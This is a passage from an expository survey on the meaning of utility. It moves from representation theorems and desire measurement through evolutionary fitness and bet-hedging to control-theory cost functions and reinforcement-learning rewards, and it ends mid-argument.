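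Choice-based utility accurately measures the strength of a person's desires only if she ranks gambles by averaging those strengths. Suppose a shopper's desires for soup, pasta and fish have strengths 0, 70 and 100 on some scale. If she averages these strengths, she switches from pasta to a gamble between fish and soup when the chance of fish reaches 0.7. Suppose a second shopper's desires have strengths 0, 49 and 100, but she is cautious and averages their square roots, which are 0, 7 and 10. She also switches at 0.7. Both shoppers satisfy all the axioms and have a choice-based utility of 0.7 for pasta, but this overstates the strength of the second shopper's desire, which is 0.49 on a scale from 0 for soup to 1 for fish, and her choices between gambles cannot reveal the error.

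The theorem can't rule out the second shopper. Ramsey seems to have understood this, since he began from what he called "a general psychological theory", on which people act in the way they think most likely to realize the objects of their desires. His axioms then state when his method of measurement applies, according to Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*. The mental-state view therefore needs psychology to support the link between desire and choice. It also needs some sense, independent of gambles, in which one desire is 49 per cent as strong as another on a scale from soup to fish, and a critic may doubt that such a sense exists.

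### Can a theorem define desire, or justify the rule?

Many philosophers have used the theorems for more than measurement, some to say what degrees of belief and desire are and others to try to prove that people ought to maximize expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can serve neither purpose.

An accurate representation of someone's preferences may be a false account of the person. We can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. Or suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires, while his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger but still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, a representation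 theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, and these no longer describe what he wants.

To define desire with the theorem, a philosopher therefore has to add that the function u is the person's actual desires. Meacham and Weisberg pose the dilemma that this addition is either a claim about real people or a stipulation about words.

The claim that real people maximize expected utility conflicts with a good deal of evidence. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. Subjects in experiments reliably make Allais's pair of choices. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in the early 1970s that people often choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. We can always say that the driver has a special love of bargains, or that someone who gives in to temptation and eats cake wanted it most at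 that moment. But if we count every impulse and bias as a desire, then utility is merely whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain.

A philosopher can claim instead that the theorem describes people only approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, such as later versions of prospect theory, are just as abstract and predict choices better. A still weaker claim is that u would describe the desires of someone who satisfied every axiom. But nobody has studied such people, and they might use another rule, as the cautious shopper does with her square roots.

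If the addition is a stipulation, it can't be false. But most people violate the axioms, so they would have no desires in the stipulated sense. Anyone who did have such desires would maximize expected utility by definition, so it would be pointless to tell them that they ought to.

A similar objection applies to using the theorems to justify maximizing expected utility. The theorems show that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. If people's preferences ought to obey the axioms, it follows only that people ought to be representable as maximizing expected utility, not that they ought to maximize it. Suppose that drinking a glass of old whisky would best satisfy Jones's desires, but he pours it down the sink. If a consistent puritan would have the same preferences, Jones has broken none of the axioms. To criticize him, we have to assume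 that the utilities in the theorem are his real desires, and that assumption faces the same dilemma as before.

Much of this argument assumes that "utility" in decision theory should mean desire in the everyday sense. A defender of the choice-summary view can reject that assumption and accept "utility" as a stipulated term, leaving only the advice to obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg object that the theorem then adds nothing, since the argument began with the axioms. This is a little too strong, because the theorem lets people turn a few settled preferences into guidance about new gambles.

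The other main premise is that expected utility describes people badly. Elliott has two replies, depending on how the description fails. If nobody's desires are as precise as real numbers, weaker axioms will give ranges instead. A diner who always takes the pasta when the chance of fish is below 0.65, always gambles when it is above 0.75, and wavers in between has a utility for pasta somewhere from 0.65 to 0.75. Ramsey thought that working out his own mathematics in full would be "like working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". If people instead combine chances and desires by some other rule, theorists can base the measurement on that rule. Prospect theory, for example, replaces each probability with a weight that also reflects the person's attitude to risk, and it has its own representation theorems.

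Elliott accepts that the theorems can't show what people really believe and want, but replies that measurement doesn't require them to. On this reading, Holmes after the blow is like a faulty thermometer. A similar approach works for Savage, who defined confidence as a preference between bets. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* keeps the connection between confidence and preference but treats them as separate attitudes, so a person could in principle have one without the other.

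This is a convincing defence of the theorems as tools of measurement, provided that psychologists can check the results against something else. It does little to justify maximizing expected utility. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, decision theorists have seldom recognized that justifying claims about rational belief and desire is a different problem from measuring beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg suggest defending expected-utility maximization as people defend ethical principles, by weighing its pros and cons and testing it against cases.

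### Preferences without a common mechanism

Dietrich and List would count any state as mental if it motivates action in the right way. Guala argues in *Preferences* that preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt, and are neither behaviour nor, in general, mental states. We can know that salt dissolves in water without knowing the chemistry that explains why. Guala calls whatever underlies a disposition its causal basis. For him, a preference is a disposition to choose that depends on the agent's beliefs about the options, and different mechanisms can serve as its causal basis.

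The mechanism behind a preference can vary even within one person. Guala imagines Tony, who once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers him one, his stomach turns and he refuses. The time after that, he feels nothing, but remembers the illness and decides against it. The third time, he refuses out of habit. On all three occasions, Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

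The same pattern of choice can also come from a mechanism that isn't psychological. Suppose a buyer compares cars two at a time and picks whichever wins on more of three features. Car X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so the buyer's preferences form a cycle. A hiring committee that votes on candidates in pairs can produce the same cycle, like the family choosing its holidays. The buyer is saving mental effort, and might do better if someone set out the options differently. That wouldn't help the committee, which needs a new voting rule. We therefore need to know the mechanism to know how to change the pattern.

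This makes Guala's account a good fit for a theory that people apply to many kinds of chooser. Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water adjust to the effort required along a well-defined demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. Researchers can vary the benefits and drawbacks of an option to find the point at which an animal switches, and they can do the same with a household or a robot. The same mathematics applies in each case, but the preferences are explained differently, which Guala summarizes as "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

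Findings about one kind of agent may not apply to another. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who devised prospect theory, found that people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. They traced such patterns to the way people simplify and evaluate options, which is a fact about human psychology and gives us no reason to expect the same of a robot.

A disposition doesn't explain everything. Guala recalls Molière's joke about the doctor who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. But if we know that Tony prefers one pizzeria to another, and how strongly, we can predict that he'll switch to the second if the first raises its prices enough.

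Much of Guala's disagreement with Dietrich and List is over the word "mental". All three think that preferences are real, that they explain choices, and that brain science can't replace them. But Guala thinks calling the preferences of people, crabs, committees and robots mental would be useful only if a single science of the mind could explain them all, and he doubts that one will.

### What a thermostat wants

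A simple household thermostat switches the heating on when its sensor reads below 20 °C and off when it reads above. If a nearby lamp warms the sensor, the heating stays off even when the room is cold. This resembles Ana's mistake about the bottle, and one might say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C and wrongly believes that it is.

On the choice-summary view, an observer may assign the thermostat a higher utility for heating than for not heating whenever its sensor reads below 20 °C. This utility function describes the thermostat in the same sense that a utility function describes a shopper, although the thermostat's is no shorter than the rule it summarizes.

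Dietrich and List's argument gives us no reason to attribute desires to a thermostat, because the best theory of it doesn't need them. The cat's behaviour was easy to explain by desire and hopeless to explain physically, but an old-fashioned thermostat has a simple physical explanation: a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit. This also covers what happens when the contacts are dirty. A functionalist with less demanding standards could still count the dial setting as a very simple desire. For Meacham and Weisberg, the thermostat would be another cash machine, which we can represent as a caretaker who never sleeps. An observer could work out the dial setting from when the heating comes on, which would be a real measurement of the dial's position.

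Guala allows that preferences can have a mechanical basis. But he says we know that crabs have preferences because their behaviour changes systematically as costs and benefits change. A simple thermostat fails this test because it keeps a room at 19 °C whether gas is cheap or expensive. Guala likewise places a drug habit outside the theory of choice if it is so rigid that price makes no difference to it. The building controller that gives up a guaranteed 19 °C for a good enough chance of 21 °C would pass the test, even though an engineer could explain how it does so.

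## Utility as fitness in evolutionary biology

A hermit crab that abandons a poor shell sooner than a good one has preferences in Guala's sense. Biologists usually explain why crabs have these preferences by natural selection. Crabs differ in how readily they abandon a shell, and some of these differences are heritable. If the crabs that keep good shells have more offspring, their way of choosing spreads, and after many generations nearly every crab chooses that way. The crabs then behave as if they were trying to have as many offspring as possible, although no crab needs to know what offspring are.

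This explanation relies on fitness, which in the simplest models is an organism's expected number of offspring. That isn't enough to explain the behavior of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, an example from Jonathan Birch's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Each evening some workers seal the nest from the outside and then die in the cold. Their sacrifice makes their sisters more likely to survive, so biologists explain it by inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.

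To find the fitness a patch offers, a biologist has to count the chicks it supports or calculate how many to expect. A bird can't raise that number by choosing the patch, whereas on the choice-summary view its choice gives the patch a higher utility. Fitness also differs from the strength of a desire, as Autzen (2023) notes in *The two faces of risk*, and from the animal's own good, since nursing wears a mother out and a parasite may thrive by killing its host.

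Autzen does see room for a behaviourist reading of animal preferences, because in 2014 Okasha and colleagues derived the maximization of inclusive fitness from axioms about an organism's choices, under certain assumptions. Those assumptions are needed because consistent choices alone don't guarantee that an organism maximizes its fitness. The bird that picked patch X in the first section made consistent choices but was more likely to die in that patch.

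### Three meanings of rationality

In his essay *Meanings of Rationality* (2006), the zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that a belief or action came from good reasoning. Economists mean that choices are consistent, so that some utility function fits them. Biologists mean that behaviour maximizes inclusive fitness in the conditions under which the species evolved.

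Reasoning can occur without consistency or fitness. A monk might think hard before vowing celibacy, and just as hard before making the pair of choices in Allais's paradox. He will have no children, and no utility function over sums of money fits his choices between gambles. Choices can also be consistent without reasoning or fitness. A moth that always flew towards the brighter of two lights would have brightness as a utility function, but it would do no reasoning and would end up in a candle flame.

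A desert plant can have fitness even though its seeds don't reason and have no consistent preference between sprouting and waiting. Some seeds sprout after the first rain, while others that are genetically identical wait a year, so a single drought can't kill them all. Over many years, the plant's line does better than it would if all the seeds did the same thing.

Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik and two colleagues with showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. Experimenters have found consistent choices in nematode worms and preference reversals in hummingbirds, so consistency is not closely related to brainpower.

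Biologists have some reason to expect animals to choose consistently. Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, in *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, note that economists base utility on consistent choice, whereas biologists assume that selection has pushed in a consistent direction. If getting more food for less effort has led to more chicks for thousands of generations, a bird that prefers food source A to B, B to C, and C to A will probably raise fewer chicks than a bird without such a cycle.

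### Walking or flying for food

It is hard to measure how a starling's choice of where to eat affects its lifetime number of offspring, so biologists who study foraging test a stand-in for fitness, which they call a currency. They propose the currency before observing the behaviour, by reasoning about what would help an animal survive and breed. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) contrast this with a common practice in economics and psychology, where researchers observe behaviour first and then specify a utility to match.

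Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, tested three currencies on starlings that could get food by walking or by flying. Walking used less energy than flying but brought in less food. For each of 11 amounts of flight required for a reward, the experimenters adjusted the amount of walking required until the birds were indifferent between the two. The method resembles finding the chance of fish at which a shopper gives up pasta, except that the experimenters varied effort instead of probability.

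The three currencies were the gross rate of gain (energy gained per unit of time), the net rate (energy gained minus energy used, per unit of time) and efficiency (energy gained per unit of energy used). Indifference points can tell them apart because each currency can predict a different one. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward contains 100 units of energy, that flying to it takes 10 seconds and uses 40 units, and that walking uses 1 unit a second. The walk would be as good as the flight if it took 10 seconds under the gross rate, about 14 seconds under the net rate, and 40 seconds under efficiency.

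- By gross rate, 10 seconds, since only gain and time matter.
- By net rate, about 14.3 seconds. The flight nets 60 units in 10 seconds, or 6 a second, and so does a walk that nets 85.7 units in 14.3 seconds.
- By efficiency, 40 seconds, because the walk then uses the same 40 units as the flight.

The real birds' indifference points strongly supported the net rate, both in their values and in how they changed as flight costs rose. Gross rate and efficiency fitted less well. This is better evidence of maximization than finding some utility function that fits, because each currency was a fixed formula whose predictions could have been wrong at any of the 11 flight costs.

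But the experimenters still used the starlings' choices to pick the currency. All three currencies were reasonable guesses about what would help a starling, and fitness reasoning alone hadn't singled one out. The experiment also didn't measure whether birds with a higher net rate of energy gain raise more young. It supports the claim that starlings choose between walking and flying as if maximizing that rate. The further claim that they maximize fitness by doing so depends on the argument for the currency.

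None of the currencies explained why the birds spent much of their time resting when they could have been feeding. Bautista and colleagues suggested that the danger from predators may differ between resting and feeding, but not much between walking and flying, in which case it would affect only the decision to rest. They also suggested that the birds' behaviour might have been affected by the fixed amounts of work in the experiment, since the effort of finding prey in the wild is unpredictable. Either suggestion could be right, but both were made after the result was known, much as an economist might add a new variable to a utility function when a customer does something unexpected.

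Fitness reasoning can also predict the shape of a utility function and when it should change. Suppose a small bird in winter needs 10 units of food by dusk to survive the night. One patch always gives 12 units, and another gives 8 or 16 with equal chance. The bird should choose the steady patch. On a colder day it needs 14 units, so it will die if it chooses the steady patch but has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one. If survival stands in for fitness, any amount that meets the bird's need has utility 1 and any smaller amount has utility 0, so the bird should gamble only when the steady patch gives less than it needs.

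This prediction is called the energy budget rule. Autzen cites a 2013 review by Kacelnik and a colleague, which concluded that most experiments fail to show the shift from gambling to caution. These results count against the rule, but they also show that it was testable. Later models allow an animal to choose repeatedly until dusk, and predict more complicated changes.

### Independent luck and shared luck

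So far we have assumed that a higher expected number of offspring means greater fitness. Whether this is right depends on whether animals of the same type have good and bad luck separately or together.

Imagine a large population of animals that live for one year, reproduce without mating, and pass on their way of choosing to all their offspring. Type S plays safe and always leaves 2 offspring. Type R takes a risk and leaves 1 or 3.6, with equal chance. (The 3.6 can be the average for an animal that had a good year.)

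First suppose that each R's outcome is independent of the others', perhaps because a predator finds some animals and misses others. In a large population about half the Rs do well every year, so the type multiplies by (1 + 3.6)/2 = 2.3. After ten generations there are about 4,143 Rs for each original R, compared with 1,024 Ss for each original S.

Now suppose each R's number of offspring depends on the weather, so that in any year every R leaves 3.6 offspring or every R leaves 1. A typical decade has five good years and five bad ones, which multiplies the Rs by 3.6⁵ × 1⁵, or about 605. S still multiplies by 1,024, so it outgrows R, although each R has the same chances as before.

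Population growth compounds from year to year, so when luck is shared, the right average is the geometric mean. For two equally likely numbers this is the square root of their product, which for R is about 1.90, less than S's 2. R's arithmetic mean growth over all possible decades is still 4,143-fold, but a few very lucky decades account for much of that. One decade in 1,024 has ten good years, which multiply the Rs about 366,000-fold. R is ahead of S after ten generations in about 38 per cent of cases, after a hundred generations in about 18 per cent, and after a thousand in fewer than one per cent.

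The biologist H. Allen Orr gave an intuitive explanation in 2007. Selection depends on relative fitness, which is how well a type does compared with the rest of the population. As a type's own output grows, its relative fitness rises more and more slowly, because that output also raises the population average. Suppose S and R start with half the population each. After a good year, R has 3.6/5.6 of the population, a gain of about 14 percentage points. After a bad year it has 1/3, a loss of about 17. The loss is larger even though R has 1.6 more offspring per animal than S in the good year and only 1 fewer in the bad year. Bernoulli's argument that an extra coin matters less to the rich has the same form.

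*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) describes two separate reasons for animals to avoid risk. The first is that each extra unit of food may bring fewer extra offspring than the last. If 1, 5 and 9 units of food lead to 1, 4 and 6 chicks, then a certain 5 units is better than an even chance of 1 or 9, because 4 chicks is more than the average of 3.5. This holds even when each bird's luck is independent of the others'. The second is that variation in the number of offspring itself lowers fitness, even if every unit of food brings one chick, but only if luck is at least partly shared or the population is small.

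Allais drew the same distinction for people. He thought someone might turn down a gamble either because extra money brings less and less satisfaction or because they dislike the spread of possible satisfactions. Orthodox expected utility theorists rejected the distinction because their utility function represents preferences between gambles, which leaves no separate attitude to risk. The two shoppers in the previous section differ in the same way, but the distinction is easier to draw for birds than for shoppers, because a biologist can count how many chicks result from each amount of food without offering the bird a gamble.

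### Does selection favour expected utility?

Robson's *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996) works out which attitudes to risk selection would favour. If each animal's luck is independent, an animal does best by maximizing expected utility, with utility equal to its number of offspring. Okasha adds that if all luck is shared, an animal still does best by maximizing expected utility, but with utility equal to the logarithm of that number. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the type with the highest average logarithm also has the highest geometric mean. In the example, the average logarithm is 0.69 for S and 0.64 for R.

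Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, presented a proof that populations with logarithmic utility would almost certainly displace all others. Okasha replies that this holds only when all risk is shared. An animal with logarithmic utility would choose S even when risks are independent, and would then lose to animals that choose R.

No utility function over an animal's own offspring ranks R and S correctly in both cases. Each R has an even chance of 1 or 3.6 offspring whether the Rs' luck is independent or shared, so any such function gives R the same expected utility in both. But that utility would have to be above S's in the independent case and below it in the shared case.

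Robson extended this with an example in which animals choose between two options. Under option A, there is an even chance that every animal taking it leaves 9 offspring or that every one leaves 1. Under option B, each animal separately has an even chance of leaving 8.5 or 1. An animal that cares only about its own offspring should take A, because it has the same odds and the same bad outcome but a better good one. But a population that takes B multiplies by 4.75 each generation, while one that takes A typically multiplies by 3. If the two populations start at the same size, the one taking B is about 99 times as large after ten typical generations.

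Selection can also favour choosing at random. For example, a third type could join S and R in a population where the same weather determines the outcome for every risk-taker. Each member of this type takes the risky option with probability 0.375 and otherwise plays safe.

| Type | Offspring per animal, good year | Offspring per animal, bad year | Growth over five good and five bad years |
|---|---|---|---|
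| S, always safe | 2 | 2 | 1,024-fold |
| R, always risky | 3.6 | 1 | 605-fold |
| Mixed, risky with probability 0.375 | 2.6 | 1.625 | 1,346-fold |

The mixed type beats both others for the same reason that the desert plant benefits from staggering its seeds. Biologists call this bet-hedging. It violates the independence axiom, under which anyone who prefers S to R must also prefer S to any lottery between the two.

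Results like these led Okasha to argue that evolution is more closely connected to non-expected utility theories than to expected utility. Economists and psychologists developed these theories, which include prospect theory, partly to account for choices like Allais's, and many of them replace probabilities with decision weights. The biologist John McNamara found in 1995 that selection can be described in the same way. The type that grows fastest also maximizes a weighted average of offspring, in which years that are bad for the population as a whole get more weight than their probability and good years get less.

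In the example, once the mixed type has taken over, a bad year gets a weight of about 0.615 instead of 0.5, and a good year gets 0.385. With those weights, R is worth 0.385 × 3.6 + 0.615 × 1 = 2, the same as S. Okasha also cites experiments in which rats violated the independence axiom in much the same way as people.

The resemblance is real, but it does not clearly favour one kind of theory. If an animal weighted the years in this way, an observer using Savage's method for inferring probabilities could conclude that it maximizes expected utility and is pessimistic about the weather. The observer could instead keep the true probabilities and use a state-dependent utility, with offspring worth more in bad years, when the animal has fewer competitors. The weights also depend on what the rest of the population is doing, whereas in prospect theory they reflect a person's attitude to the chances.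 Okasha leaves open whether evolution can explain the particular violations that experimenters have found in people.

He also reports a way to restore expected utility, which the economist Philip Curry proposed in 2001, building on earlier work by the biologist Alan Grafen. Curry defines an animal's utility as its number of offspring divided by the population average. In a population of Ss, an R would leave 1.8 times the average in a good year and half the average in a bad one, an expected value of 1.15. In a population of Rs, an S would have an expected value of about 1.28. An animal that maximised its expected utility would therefore choose whichever option was rare. When 37.5 per cent of the population takes the risk, both options have an expected value of exactly 1, so no animal can do better by switching.

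Describing the outcomes more fully removes the violation, as it did for Savage's picnicker. Okasha doubts that animals could have such a utility function, since they would have to keep track of how many offspring the rest of the population was having. He thinks selection may instead produce animals that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, and that sometimes violate the axioms. Another possibility is that an organism doesn't need to care about any of these things. A plant, for example, can hedge its bets just by producing a fixed proportion of late seeds.

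The contrast between shared and independent luck also depends on the model. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report that it disappears if births and deaths happen continuously at rates that don't vary with age. It generally returns when the rates vary with age, although selection then doesn't always favour independent risks. They also describe experiments from 2024 in which people were more averse to a risk they shared with others than to one they faced separately, even when they shared it only with others in the laboratory. The result fits Robson's prediction, but it can't show that the attitude evolved for the reason he gave.

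### Why utility would differ from fitness

Even if selection favours animals that leave more offspring, food, sex and the like could be better goals for them than offspring. *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?* (Robson 2001) and Robson's later chapter with Robalino explain that this is because a parent has too few offspring to learn from.

Suppose option A brings 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise, and option B brings 2 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise. An animal that tries each once, commits to whichever went better and chooses at random after a tie will settle on B a third of the time. Its choice will bring about 1.56 offspring on average, compared with 1.67 for an animal that inherits a preference for A. If each animal's luck is independent of the others' and trying the options doesn't reduce an animal's offspring, after ten generations there will be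 about twice as many animals with the inherited preference as without it.

Inherited preferences can't cover everything, because local conditions change too fast. Robson and Robalino compare this to a firm's owner who can't watch the shop floor and gives the manager an incentive instead. Many generations of selection can favour a taste for a balanced diet, but the animal has to find out for itself which hillside has berries this week. A ranking of foods lets it combine the inherited taste with what it has learned. This is a good argument for some inner ranking of food and other goods. It also implies that utility and fitness are different quantities, since the animal's utility depends on berries while its fitness depends on offspring. Robson and Robalino go on to argue that utility is measurable activity in the brain.

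Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, accepts that fitness and utility may often rank options in the same order, but thinks it is riskier to assume that they play the same role in evolutionary biology and economics. Selection improves a trait in small steps and can get stuck before reaching the best version, whereas a chooser in economic theory picks the best option available, however different it is from her previous choices.

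His main example concerns changing the standard instead of the behaviour. Prairie dogs that suffer from extremes of temperature could evolve greater resistance to them or dig tunnels where the temperature is steadier. Biologists can compare the two by the number of offspring each leaves. If resistant animals leave 2.2 offspring and tunnellers leave 2.4 after accounting for the effort of digging, we can expect tunnelling to spread.

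Suppose a woman wants a new car, and could either buy one or talk herself into preferring her old one. Before the change in preferences, her utility might be 1 for the new car and 0 for the old one, and afterwards the reverse. Each scale represents only one set of preferences, so the two 1s can't be compared. After the change, the old car's utility could just as well be 100 or −5, as long as the new car's was lower. The claim that she would do equally well by changing her mind therefore has no meaning in the theory without some further fact, such as how much pleasure she would get.

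Schulz concludes that fitness and utility lead to the same outcome only if they rank the options alike, small improvements lead to the best option overall, and the problem involves either one utility function or several whose utilities we can compare. The starlings come close to meeting these conditions when they choose between walking and flying, since their task stays the same and the best amount of each is easy to reach. An animal whose tastes change as it grows up is a harder case because its utility function changes too.

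### The individual as a maximizing agent

Much of this work treats an animal as an agent with a goal, but population genetics describes changes in gene frequencies. Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, set out to connect the two with proofs. He took Darwin's central argument to be that inheritance and differences in reproduction can produce the appearance of design. Population genetics now describes the inheritance and reproduction mathematically, and optimization theory describes the design by treating the individual as a maximizer. If the two theories correspond precisely, biologists are justified in asking what an animal should do to maximize its fitness, even when they know nothing about its genes.

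The mixed population is an example of the correspondence Grafen had in mind. When 37.5 per cent of the animals take the risk, each animal maximizes its expected relative number of offspring, and selection is not expected to change how common either option is.

The reverse inference is less safe, because gene frequencies can also be stable when many individuals are doing badly. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection, while those with two copies have a serious disease. A child of two carriers has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies. Parents can't ensure that a child inherits exactly one copy, so the gene's frequency can stay constant while some children in every generation have a genotype far from the best one.

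Population geneticists have long used examples like this to show that selection need not maximize anything. Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, still support the aim of giving the idea of design a formal meaning. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, compare several definitions of fitness maximization to find the conditions under which we can regard individuals as maximizing agents. It seems right to treat Grafen's analogy this way, as a result that holds under stated conditions rather than as a general law of evolution.

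Even when something is maximized, it may not be the individual's goal. An animal that takes Robson's option B has 4.75 expected offspring, fewer than the 5 it would have with option A. Birch describes this as a conflict of interest between the animal and its gene. He compares the gene to an investor who owns shares in several companies and persuades them all to move abroad because a crisis may hit the whole country, although each company expects to lose by moving. The investor cares only about risks that would hit all the companies together. On Grafen's measure there is no such conflict, because the animal's goal is its number of offspring relative to the population average. Birch himself thinks that treating a gene as an agent involves more fiction than treating an animal as one, because only the animal really faces options.

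## Utility as an objective written by a designer

Grafen's analogy treats an animal as if it had been given a quantity to maximize. Engineers actually give machines such a quantity, either a cost to minimize or a reward to maximize, and then compute or train the behaviour that does best by that measure. Biologists had to guess what starlings maximize and test the guess against the birds' choices, whereas we can usually look up the cost function that an engineer meant a controller to minimize.

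The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents a standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator. The designer chooses a positive weight for each kind of error and for each control input, such as a motor's force. The cost is the weighted sum of the squared errors and inputs, added up over time. A calculation then produces the control law, a rule for setting the inputs from the system's current state. If the task ends at a fixed time, the designer also chooses a cost for any error remaining at the end, and the calculation works backwards from that final cost.

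### Controlling a reactor

Suppose a chemical reactor has to stay at a set temperature. A warmer mixture reacts faster and gives off more heat, so an uncorrected error grows. Let x be the number of degrees above the target and u the heating that the controller applies, in degrees per minute (negative for cooling). Then dx/dt = ax + u, where a is the rate at which an uncorrected error grows. The designer chooses the penalty at each moment, qx² + ru², where q is the weight on error and r the weight on heating or cooling.

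Under the rule u = −kx, the error decays to zero only if k is greater than a. From an initial error x₀, the total cost is x₀²(q + rk²)/(2(k − a)). This cost is high when k is barely above a, because the error decays slowly, and when k is very large, because the controller uses a lot of effort. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to k is zero, which gives k² − 2ak − q/r = 0. The solution greater than a is k = a + √(a² + q/r).

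With a = 1, q = 3 and r = 1, the best k is 3. Correcting an error of one degree then has a total cost of 3, compared with 3.5 for k = 2 and about 3.17 for k = 4. More complicated rules can't do better, because for this reactor 3x² + u² equals (u + 3x)² minus the rate of change of 3x². Any run with a finite total cost ends at the target temperature, so the second term adds up to 3x₀² whatever the controller does. The first term is never negative, and it stays at zero only if u = −3x throughout.

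The shopper's utilities in the first section came from her choices, but here the numbers 3 and 1 came before the rule. We can also use them to predict how the engineer will change the rule. If the penalty on effort falls, so that q/r rises from 3 to 8, k should rise from 3 to 4.

### Which rules are optimal for some cost?

According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), the engineer Rudolf Kalman reversed the problem in 1964 by asking whether every linear rule that stabilizes a linear system is optimal for some meaningful cost, and he found that some are not. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba had already looked for criteria that would make a given policy optimal, and found methods for some simple cases.

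In the reactor, the rule u = −1.5x brings the temperature back to the target because k = 1.5 is greater than a = 1. But no cost function qx² + ru² with q ≥ 0 and r > 0 makes this rule optimal. The best k satisfies q/r = k² − 2ak, which here is 2.25 − 3 = −0.75, so if the weight on effort, r, is positive, the weight on error, q, must be negative.

This is because the rule wastes effort. For an initial error of one degree, it gives a total squared error of 1 and a total squared effort of 2.25. The stronger rule u = −2x reduces these totals to 0.5 and 2. Correcting the error too gently gives it time to grow, which takes more effort in total. A designer who dislikes both error and effort therefore has no reason to choose k = 1.5.

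Kalman's general condition concerns a quantity called the return difference. If an engineer cuts the feedback loop at the control input and sends in a steady oscillation, a signal comes back around the loop. The return difference is the signal sent in minus the signal that comes back, divided by the signal sent in. For a system dx/dt = Ax + bu with one input and the rule u = −Kx, it is 1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹b at frequency ω. Subject to some technical conditions, a stabilizing rule is optimal for a cost of the standard form if and only if the return difference has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency.

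For the reactor, the squared magnitude is (ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1). This is (ω² + 4)/(ω² + 1) when k = 3, which is always above 1, and (ω² + 0.25)/(ω² + 1) when k = 1.5, which is always below 1. A stabilizing rule passes if k is at least 2, which agrees with the calculation of q/r. (At exactly 2, q is 0, and the rule is the best only among those that bring the temperature back to the target.) So any rule that is optimal for a positive q would still stabilize the reactor if the heating and cooling worked at half strength, whereas u = −1.5x would become u = −0.75x and the temperature would run away.

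All this depends on the form of the cost. The rule u = −1.5x is optimal for the cost (u + 1.5x)², because it keeps the cost at zero. But this cost only measures departure from the rule. An engineer could write a similar cost for any rule, so being optimal in this sense is no reason to want the rule.

A more informative cost gives the same rule. Suppose the designer doesn't mind effort but wants to avoid rapid temperature changes, perhaps because they crack the lining. The cost could be the squared rate of change plus 0.25x². If the designer treats the rate of change, v = x + u, as the thing to choose, the best choice is v = −0.5x, which means u = −1.5x. The rule is therefore optimal for this designer, although the same behaviour was wasteful for another.

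This second cost contains a product of x and u, which the standard form leaves out. Allowing a broader class of quadratic costs can change the answer to Kalman's question from no to yes. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that, for systems that change in discrete steps, every stabilizing linear rule is optimal for some positive-definite quadratic cost, meaning one that is above zero unless the state and the input are both zero. Engineers can use this result to find a cost that matches a controller they already have. A cost found this way came after the behaviour, so it is no evidence of why anyone wanted that behaviour. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) studies how to recover the separate weights on error, effort and final error from a known optimal rule.

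### From costs to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to act in ways that increase the total. Unlike the reactor's engineer, the program's designer usually can't calculate the best behaviour, but still chooses the reward first. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of such rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

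A designer's goal can be modelled as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. If the relation satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, then von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives every history a utility. The designer can easily turn these utilities into rewards by rewarding each step with the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. But such a reward may depend on the whole history, so calculating it could require remembering everything that has happened. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

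For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the lottery A with t added at the start of every history. For each t there must be a number γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

(1/(1 + γ)) (t·A) + (γ/(1 + γ)) B ~ (1/(1 + γ)) (t·B) + (γ/(1 + γ)) A.

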